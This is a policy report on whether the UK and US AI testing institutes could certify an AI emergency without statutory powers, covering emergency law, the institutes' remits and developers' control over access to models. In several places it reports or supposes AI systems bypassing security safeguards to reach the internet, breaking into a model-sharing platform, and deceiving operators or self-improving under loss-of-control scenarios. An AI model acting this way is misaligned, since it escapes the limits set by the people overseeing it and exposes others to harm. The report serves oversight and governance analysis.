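# Could AI safety institutes certify an AI emergency without statutory powers?

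## What would certifying an AI emergency involve?

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI capability or incident threatens serious harm before ordinary policy-making can deal with it. Governments have general laws for emergencies, and the British and American governments employ people who test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. If a prime minister or president has to decide whether an AI emergency exists, those testers are the obvious people to ask. However, they have no statutory powers, and they see unreleased models only because developers agree to give them access.

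The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In June 2026, AISI said it had more than 100 technical specialists and £66 million a year in funding.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National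 Security Testing*.

The definition of an AI emergency excludes harms that are slow or small. Job losses spread over a decade may be serious, but a legislature has time to respond to them. A chatbot that leaks a few customers' addresses is an incident, but too small to be an emergency. The definition covers both incidents and capabilities. In November 2026, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The outage was obvious without an expert institute, though experts may well have to establish what part AI played. A dangerous capability can show up in tests weeks before it does any damage, and until then the testers and the developer may be the only people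 who know about it. An expert finding would therefore matter most for capabilities.

### A finding on a Friday

Suppose AISI's testers have just finished testing a model that is not on sale. Its developer, an American company, has been using it internally for some weeks to write code and run experiments, and gave AISI access under a voluntary agreement. The testers conclude that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and that it tries to get round the controls on its own internet access. They think it is already dangerous on the company's own machines.

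Something close to the second half of this has happened. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI on its own initiative paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

On the imagined Friday, the testers can tell their director, who can tell the company and the Cabinet Office. The director could also call CAISSI, since the company is American and the US government has far more influence over it. Going public is riskier, because a developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. None of these warnings has any legal consequence, so the company and ministers can act within the hour or wait until Monday. The company may switch the model off, tighten its controls, or dispute the result and carry on over the weekend.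 A minister may telephone the company's chief executive.

### Advising, certifying and declaring

To *advise* is to give decision-makers an assessment that does not trigger any action by itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in its letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026, where it warned that AI capabilities could outrun the human ability to control them and openly acknowledged its uncertainty. AISI's public reports are also advice, but more cautious still. When AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented it as a source of data and expressly not as policy recommendations.

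An expert body *certifies* an emergency when it formally finds that stated conditions for one hold. Britain's annual roadworthiness test for older cars is an everyday example of certification. A mechanic checks the car against a published list of defects and passes or fails it, and with few exceptions the owner may not drive the car on the road without a current pass. AISI might, hypothetically, publish three conditions in advance: that a model completes a specified attack on a realistic network in at least half of its attempts, that AISI's staff can defeat the developer's safeguards within a week, and that the model is already running with a connection to the internet. Testers would then check the model against the list, and if all three conditions held, the director would sign a finding to that effect.

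Certification differs from advice because it relies on a list of conditions. AISI already produces numbers that could go into one. The department's summary of the trends report put the success rate of AI models on apprentice-level cyber tasks at under 9 per cent in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. But somebody would still have to set the score at which an emergency begins. That is partly a judgement about how much risk a country will bear, which testers have no special standing to make. Once the conditions are public, outsiders can check the finding against them, and a director under pressure has less room to soften it. However, the list would not cover a danger that nobody foresaw when drawing it up, and testers could only give advice about such a danger, however alarming they found it.

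To *declare* an emergency is to invoke emergency powers in law, and only a person or body named in law can do it. In his first term, President Trump declared a national emergency to secure money that Congress had refused him for a border wall. The dispute over that declaration was about money and politics, and he did not need an expert body to certify the emergency first. A minister can also receive a certificate and not declare an emergency.

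Certification can still have consequences in two ways, one of which is through law. A legislature can write a trigger clause, which attaches automatic consequences to another body's finding, whether or not the government of the day finds them convenient. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline for legislation includes independent safety testing, backed by government authority to block models that fail, and compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. The risk assessments would cover the Friday model, which a check at public release would miss. This is a company's proposal, and even under its terms an official might still have to choose to use the blocking power, in which case the tester's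 finding would allow a model to be blocked but not require it.

A finding can also take effect because people believe it is right, or because they would look reckless if they ignored it. NIST describes its center's agreements with developers as "driving voluntary product improvements". The testers report a weakness and the company fixes it, though the report has no legal force. Governments respond in the same way. The day after the date on AISI's letter, Burnham asked the institute to publish it and announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records. No statute obliged him to do either. Belief works faster than legislation but is much less reliable, because it depends on the institute's reputation and the temperament of whoever receives the finding.

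### Who can declare an emergency now

In the UK the power lies in Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. The Act gives a closed list of what counts as damage to human welfare, including loss of life, injury, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The list consists of effects, so it does not mention AI or any other cause, but a capable enough AI system could bring about most of them. The event may also occur outside the UK, which matters because most of the leading developers are American.

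The nearest thing in British law to declaring an AI emergency is the statement that must open any emergency regulations made under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. The monarch can make these regulations by Order in Council, a formal order on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, a senior minister (the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury) can make them alone. Section 21, unamended in the official text in July 2026, requires whoever makes the regulations to be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that new provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and that the need is urgent. The opening statement must specify the emergency and declare that these three conditions are met.

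A minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days, counting the day of laying, unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after the minister makes them, or on an earlier date if they specify one, though the minister may then make new ones. If a minister made regulations about the Friday model on the Saturday and laid them on the Monday, they would lapse at the end of the following Sunday unless both Houses had approved them.

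Within those limits, emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament can, with some exceptions. The Act expressly mentions banning activities and requisitioning property, with or without compensation. But the regulations must name the parts or regions of the United Kingdom in which they take effect. A minister could use them to stop people in Britain from using a model, but would find it much harder to stop the model running on a server in California.

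Part 2 gives AISI no formal role. It names no expert body and does not oblige the minister to take expert advice. It does oblige ministers to consult the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on regulations that concern them, but they can skip this if the matter is urgent. The minister must be satisfied that the conditions for an emergency are met, and a finding from AISI could help with that, above all on whether harm is "about to occur", the hardest condition to meet when the only evidence is a dangerous capability. Emergency regulations can confer functions on any specified person, so a minister could give AISI the power to inspect companies or give them orders, but only after deciding that there was an emergency. The law may change, since the UK government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* is part of a review of the whole Act.

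In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the power to declare a national emergency to the President alone, according to the official code on govinfo. The law sets no test comparable to the British conditions. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the only statutory limit on what kind of event qualifies is the word "emergency". A declaration lasts a year, and presidents routinely renew them, although Congress can vote to end one.

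An American emergency declaration only opens up powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. *50 U.S.C. § 1631*, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the President to specify which provisions he or his officers will use before anyone can exercise those powers. For the Friday model, White House lawyers would have to find a statute that permits the particular order they want to give the company. Courts can review disputes over the use of such powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*. CAISSI, like AISI, has no role in the declaration. The President needs no particular facts to declare an emergency, so he doesn't need a finding from CAISSI, and a finding would not oblige him to declare one.

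### False alarms and missed emergencies

Whoever makes the finding can raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency. After a false alarm, a developer shuts down a safe model, and its customers lose a service they may rely on. OpenAI said that its September pause, which it chose to make, hurt it competitively. A false alarm also harms the institute, because developers become warier of lending it models and ministers take its next warning less seriously.

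Missing an emergency allows harm that a prompt response would have prevented. Less obviously, companies can mistake a testing institute's silence for clearance. A company that has given AISI its model to test and received no warning may proceed more boldly than one that never had its model tested.

An institute that certifies emergencies on weaker evidence will miss fewer real ones but raise more false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss that acting now would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is better on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the cost of a needless shutdown, the threshold is 10 per cent, and for a catastrophe it would be far lower. But an institute that raised the alarm whenever it was 10 per cent sure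 would, if its estimates were sound, be wrong nine times in ten, and few people would take its warnings seriously after the third or fourth false alarm.

This is a good reason to have one body certify an emergency and another declare it. Testers are equipped to estimate *p*, but people who answer to voters should judge how large *C* and *L* are and who should bear them. An institute that states its uncertainty and leaves the shutdown decision to a minister can report a 10 per cent risk honestly without raising a false alarm. A trigger clause is less flexible, because the legislature has to set the threshold in advance, for models that do not yet exist.

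### Four tests for a certifier

This report uses four tests to judge whether AISI or CAISSI could credibly certify an AI emergency: access, measurement, independence and effect. The tests were devised for this report and do not come from any statute or official guidance.

*Access* means whether the body sees the evidence. The Friday case generously assumed that it did. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI; the Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Both can be true, and an institute that sees most models may still miss the dangerous one. Access to evidence about incidents is also uncertain. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a letter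 on the UK Parliament's committees site said the government should explain what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

*Measurement* concerns whether the body's methods can support the finding. A test can show that a model completed an attack in a laboratory. An emergency finding also requires evidence that the model could do so outside the laboratory, that the safeguards would not stop it, and that the harm is close. Each step adds uncertainty, and the evidence may be strong enough for the first but not the third.

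*Independence* means that the body can speak against the wishes of its own government and of the developers. AISI is part of the department that would handle the political consequences of an alarm. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with developers in 2026 to reflect the Secretary of Commerce's directives. Neither fact proves that anyone would suppress a finding, but readers have little reason to trust a certificate if they suspect that the body would not have issued an unwelcome one.

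The *effect* test is whether anyone must act on the finding or, if not, whether anyone will. Present British and American emergency law requires no one to act, so the finding has to persuade people, and its ability to do so depends on the other three tests. A minister can easily justify delay if he or she doubts that the testers saw the right model, measured the right thing, or were free to report what they found.

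## What are the UK and US institutes legally able and asked to do?

The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes within days of each other in November 2023. Neither Parliament nor Congress passed an act to create them, so they are not statutory bodies, whose existence, duties or powers are set by a legislature. Their tasks come from policy papers, press releases and ministerial statements, which ministers can replace, as they did in both countries in 2025.

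### The UK institute's founding terms

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out its terms. It is a Command Paper, which a minister presents to Parliament and which has no legal force. British ministers can set up a team of civil servants without legislation, provided that Parliament votes the money. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself on its website as a directorate, which is part of a government department and has no legal personality of its own.

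According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and it is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Its main work is evaluation, which the paper defines in a way that excludes pass/fail tests and conditions for deployment. Certifying an emergency would require something very like a pass/fail test. These terms therefore make the institute an adviser, though the government hoped that its evaluations would act as "an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks".

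No statute would prevent a minister from revising these terms and asking AISI to certify emergencies, but the next minister could withdraw the request just as easily.

### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or fine one that refuses. It also cannot block a release or make a company withdraw a model already in use. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, but the founding paper says only that the government "will seek" the same for the institute. The government also said in 2023 that it was developing processes for companies to act on risks that governments identified, but those too needed the companies' cooperation.

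AISI cannot bind a minister or require one to explain ignoring its warning. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told MPs in April 2026 that its role is to build an evidence base and inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Parliament has little control over AISI. Acts that set up British regulators usually require them to report to Parliament every year, but no such act covers AISI. MPs can still ask to meet its staff, with mixed results. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting and had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. The delay is a minor matter, but a committee dealing with a statutory regulator could at least point to a legal duty.

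Members of both Houses have asked ministers whether they will give AISI powers. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, replied that the government intended to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). But by July, when asked directly about statutory powers for AISI, she made no commitment and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October, when a member asked about binding regulatory functions (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

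Under regulation at the point of use, the data protection regulator, for example, deals with a firm that feeds customers' records into a chatbot. This is sensible for ordinary products, but it would not have covered the Friday model. An AI emergency that starts with internal deployment in another country may have no point of use in Britain until it causes harm there.

### The new name of February 2025

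Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

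In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed four priorities for evaluation, one of them societal impacts, including bias, psychological harm and effects on democracy. The institute's stated remit shrank, but Hogarth may have been right about how staff spent their time, since the paper's list doesn't show how many people worked on each priority.

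The press release presented AI mainly as a tool for people who want to do harm. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that risks might also come "from the models themselves", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) repeated the point and wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The instruction confirms that the minister decides what AISI works on.

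### The Cabinet Office and the new money

AISI's host department changed in July 2026, shortly after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that a minister announced the transfer in a written statement on 21 July, with the wider reorganisation to take effect that day "where possible". The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, says that AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office" and that other departments will take over the rest of the science department's functions. On 24 July, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named the destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that brings together 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office.

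These documents give the exact date of the decision to move the AI Security Institute, but not the date the move was completed. The institute's GOV.UK page now correctly lists it under the Cabinet Office. Its own website, which still placed it in the science department in October, is out of date.

The transfer gave AISI no new powers, but it put the institute in the department that coordinates the government's response to emergencies, and much closer to the Prime Minister. AISI's warnings should now reach both more directly. The institute already had a link to the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). However, the Cabinet Office also houses a new AI Taskforce whose job is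 to spread the use of AI and generate growth.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argued that breaking up the science department would scatter its expertise and make coordination harder. She noted that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments. This would matter in an emergency if officials had to work out quickly who was in charge.

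AISI's budget is growing. The founding paper promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years this money covers, although it specified three years for a smaller grant to another AI institute. If the £120 million is also spread over three years, it adds £40 million a year to the £66 million that AISI reported in June, whereas if it is for a single year, the budget almost triples.

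The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as operating a computer. If an emergency begins with such an incident, the government may well get its first facts from the new unit, and AISI would then mainly judge the AI's capabilities.

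### The American center

Two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute and placed the institute in NIST, which develops measurements and voluntary technical standards. The order used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left the institute in place.

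The center works within NIST's general statutory authority. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to develop voluntary AI standards and a framework for managing AI risks. When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the center into CAISI in June 2025, Congress had passed no act to establish it, although members had introduced bills to do so. The explanatory statement that accompanied the March 2024 spending law allotted the institute up to $10 million from NIST's budget, less than a sixth of what AISI had in 2026. This funding gave it no authority over developers.

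The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the new terms. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and be industry's main contact in the federal government. The statement does not give CAISI the power to demand a model, stop a release, fine a company, or oblige the Secretary or the President to act on its results.

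One of CAISI's tasks in the statement is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which would be awkward for a body that certified emergencies. If its testers found an American model dangerous, foreign governments would want to restrict it, and CAISI would have to decide whether its own finding made the restriction necessary.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also asked CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies with expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It called for evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions, assessments of weaknesses in foreign AI systems used in American infrastructure, and help in preparing the country's incident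 response teams to deal with AI. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies and created no powers over companies. Its section on incident response would be useful in an emergency, but it calls for standards and preparation and gives CAISI no authority to decide that an emergency has begun.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* shows that the center was using its present name, CAISSI, by late October 2026. The article describes 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, which the center developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The two announced their partnership in February 2025, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute, and their work has continued through two changes of name. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop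 that the government has to make the policy decisions, and the center's own terms divide the work the same way.

### Which dangers are in each remit

The table compares AISI's founding paper with the British and American texts of 2025.

| Danger | AISI, November 2023 | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
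| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not singled out | Included, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Bias and other effects on society | One of four priorities | Bias and free speech dropped | Not among its tasks |
| Loss of control | One of four priorities | Raised as a possible future risk | Not mentioned |

Loss of control means people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed testing AI systems for abilities that might lead to it, such as deceiving human operators, copying themselves without help and adapting to attempts to intervene. It also considered tracking the use of AI to create more powerful AI, the first step towards recursive self-improvement.

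A loss-of-control emergency would probably still fall within AISI's remit. Kyle's wording in 2025 was cautious, but eight months later Lloyd listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October 2026 Narayan gave AISI a part in developing ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, and promised amendments to a cyber security bill to help protect organisations from loss-of-control risks. Burnham also asked AISI to publish its November letter about this danger, which suggests he considered the subject part of its remit.

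The American position is less clear. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, and a model that escapes its controls and breaks into another company's network is clearly a cybersecurity risk. The requirement that risks be "demonstrable" is harder to meet, because a model that deceives its testers, or has begun to speed up work on its own successor, may do no visible damage for months. An official who wanted to keep CAISI from examining such behavior could say that nobody had demonstrated any risk.

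The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in AI systems made by America's adversaries. That would clearly cover a Chinese model that hid its behaviour from its users. If an American model hid its behaviour from its own developer, CAISI would have to rely on the general phrase about capabilities that may pose risks to national security. The AI Action Plan partly fills this gap by making the center a partner in a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. However, this research role is not an instruction to test the latest models for signs that they are escaping control.

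CAISI's terms plainly covered the Friday model's ability to break into networks, but only arguably covered its attempts to get round internet controls. AISI's terms covered both. Neither set of terms is law, so testers who reported a danger outside those terms would not be acting unlawfully. But they would be easier to ignore, and a minister could tell them to go back to their assigned work.

### A retreat from safety or a way to survive?

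Some people see the 2025 changes as a retreat from safety. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that Britain renamed its institute amid controversy over signs that the government was reducing its focus on AI safety, and after the UK and the US had refused to sign a new international agreement on AI. In Washington, Lutnick presented his changes as an end to "censorship and regulations" that others had imposed in the name of national security. Both governments removed the word "safety" from the name, and the American statement also left out loss of control, which many researchers consider the gravest danger.

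In response to the British change, Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the use of AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluations kept well away from industry partnerships. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day that it renamed AISI, which tests Anthropic's models among others. AISI's founding paper says the institute will not designate any system as safe, which addresses part of Khlaaf's worry.

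A kinder reading is that the changes described the institutes' most important work in terms that new governments would fund. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the American center's core mission continuing under a new name. The record since then mostly supports him. The Trump administration had revoked the executive order and was hostile to regulation, yet it kept the center and gave it more to do. In Britain, a new prime minister abolished the department that hosted AISI but kept the institute and gave it more money. Nobody can show that either body would have closed under its old name, so the claim that the changes saved them is a guess, though a plausible one in the American case.

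The British changes removed little that matters in an emergency. Biased decisions and restrictions on speech can do serious harm, but seldom too fast for ordinary policy-making to respond, and AISI kept the faster-moving dangers in its remit. The American statement of 2025 also kept the cyber, chemical and biological risks, which may be the most likely causes of an emergency in the next few years. It doesn't mention loss of control, a gap the center's staff could work around only as long as the Secretary of Commerce let them. Carson himself added that lawmakers still had to make sure the center had enough resources and authority.

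## Can they see an emergency if developers decide what to show them?

AISI and CAISSI test what developers agree to share with them. In September 2026 this arrangement partly broke down for AISI, reportedly after the White House intervened. Weeks later, an outside study concluded that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the evidence came from models Anthropic had not released.

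### From agreement to publication

Voluntary access begins with an agreement between the developer and the tester. The Indian Express reports that AISI's agreements give it access to models before deployment so that it can assess their capabilities and risks. The two sides also have to agree on what else the developer will share and who controls publication.

The developer chooses which version of the model to give testers. Developers often keep training a model and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before release, so testers may get an earlier version than customers do. If the later training makes the model better at breaking into networks, the test results will look too reassuring. Testers can repeat their most important tests on the final version if the developer supplies it in time.

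The developer also sets the release date, which limits the time for testing. A team with one week can run tests it has already built. If the model does something unexpected, the team needs longer to find out how reliably it does so, but a company that has announced a launch has little reason to wait.

Test results also depend on safeguards, such as the filters many developers use to block dangerous requests. If the developer leaves the filters on, testers learn what an ordinary customer could do with the model. If it switches them off, testers learn what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating the filters, and what the company's own staff could do with an unfiltered version. A finding of emergency may need both sets of results, because a capability that the filters block on the public service can still be dangerous on the company's own machines.

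Finally, the developer may want to review the results before anyone publishes them, mainly to protect trade secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts. Anthropic then described three levels of access for private evaluators:

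| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval, but with redactions |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as on the second level |

Evaluators on the upper two levels can publicly question a redaction but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. On the first level, Anthropic could keep a finding of emergency from appearing at all. A government institute working on such terms could still give ministers a confidential finding if its agreement let it pass on what it had seen.

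### The interruption of September 2026

Earlier in 2026, the US government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The dispute over British testing concerned a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced it, the company said that only a set of American organisations had access. It added that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to the Greek news report *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* from enikos.gr.

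AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in the published letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. De Zoete stressed that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before their release.

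On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. The official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which seems inconsistent with that policy unless American testers had already finished with Astra.

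A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Publicly, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, although Mint names only Mythos 5.1.

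AISI and Anthropic have both confirmed that British testers did not have Mythos 5.1. The evidence for the White House's request is fairly strong because, although it comes from unnamed officials, officials in both governments vouched for it. It is much less clear whether OpenAI withheld a model.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine described this as a resumption of testing after the Trump administration had "blocked" access for testers outside the US, a stronger word than the September reports used. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Narayan's example of a Google model does not show that AISI had received the model it was missing. He did not list every model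 under test, so outsiders cannot easily tell which ones AISI has not seen.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time from Politico's report to press coverage of a White House reversal on 11 October. AISI was without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because de Zoete wrote his letter before Politico's report appeared.

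The Americans had a respectable reason for wanting access first. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software will also find them in American government systems, and it makes sense to fix those weaknesses before more people get the model. But the most dangerous new models are also the most likely to cause an emergency. While AISI lacked Mythos 5.1, it could not have made a finding about that model from its own tests and would have had to rely on whatever the US government chose to tell it.

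The episode also gives reason to doubt that access depends mainly on a developer's goodwill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and more outside scrutiny in an essay on 12 September, yet his company appears to have followed the White House's request. If a British law had compelled access, Anthropic would have had to choose which government to obey. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but conceded that a country relying on other people's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

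### Models in use before any release

Even if every government agreed to give AISI access, pre-deployment evaluation would still start late. Testers usually receive a model because its developer plans to release it. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for months, longer than in the Friday case, and its successor may already be in training. Recursive self-improvement would happen during this internal deployment. A company that found a model most valuable as a researcher might never release it, and so never send it to testers.

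The best public evidence about this stage comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. From mid-August to late October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

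METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast that number rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account of the assessment, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

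Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training these models, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic had put the speed-up at about 1.7 in a recent system card, the document a developer publishes when it releases a model. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

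METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it was substantially uncertain. Staff said that AI mainly helped human researchers work faster and was not yet doing research alone. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement, because that requires little or no human involvement.

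Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had itself criticised the company's use of a staff survey. It objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

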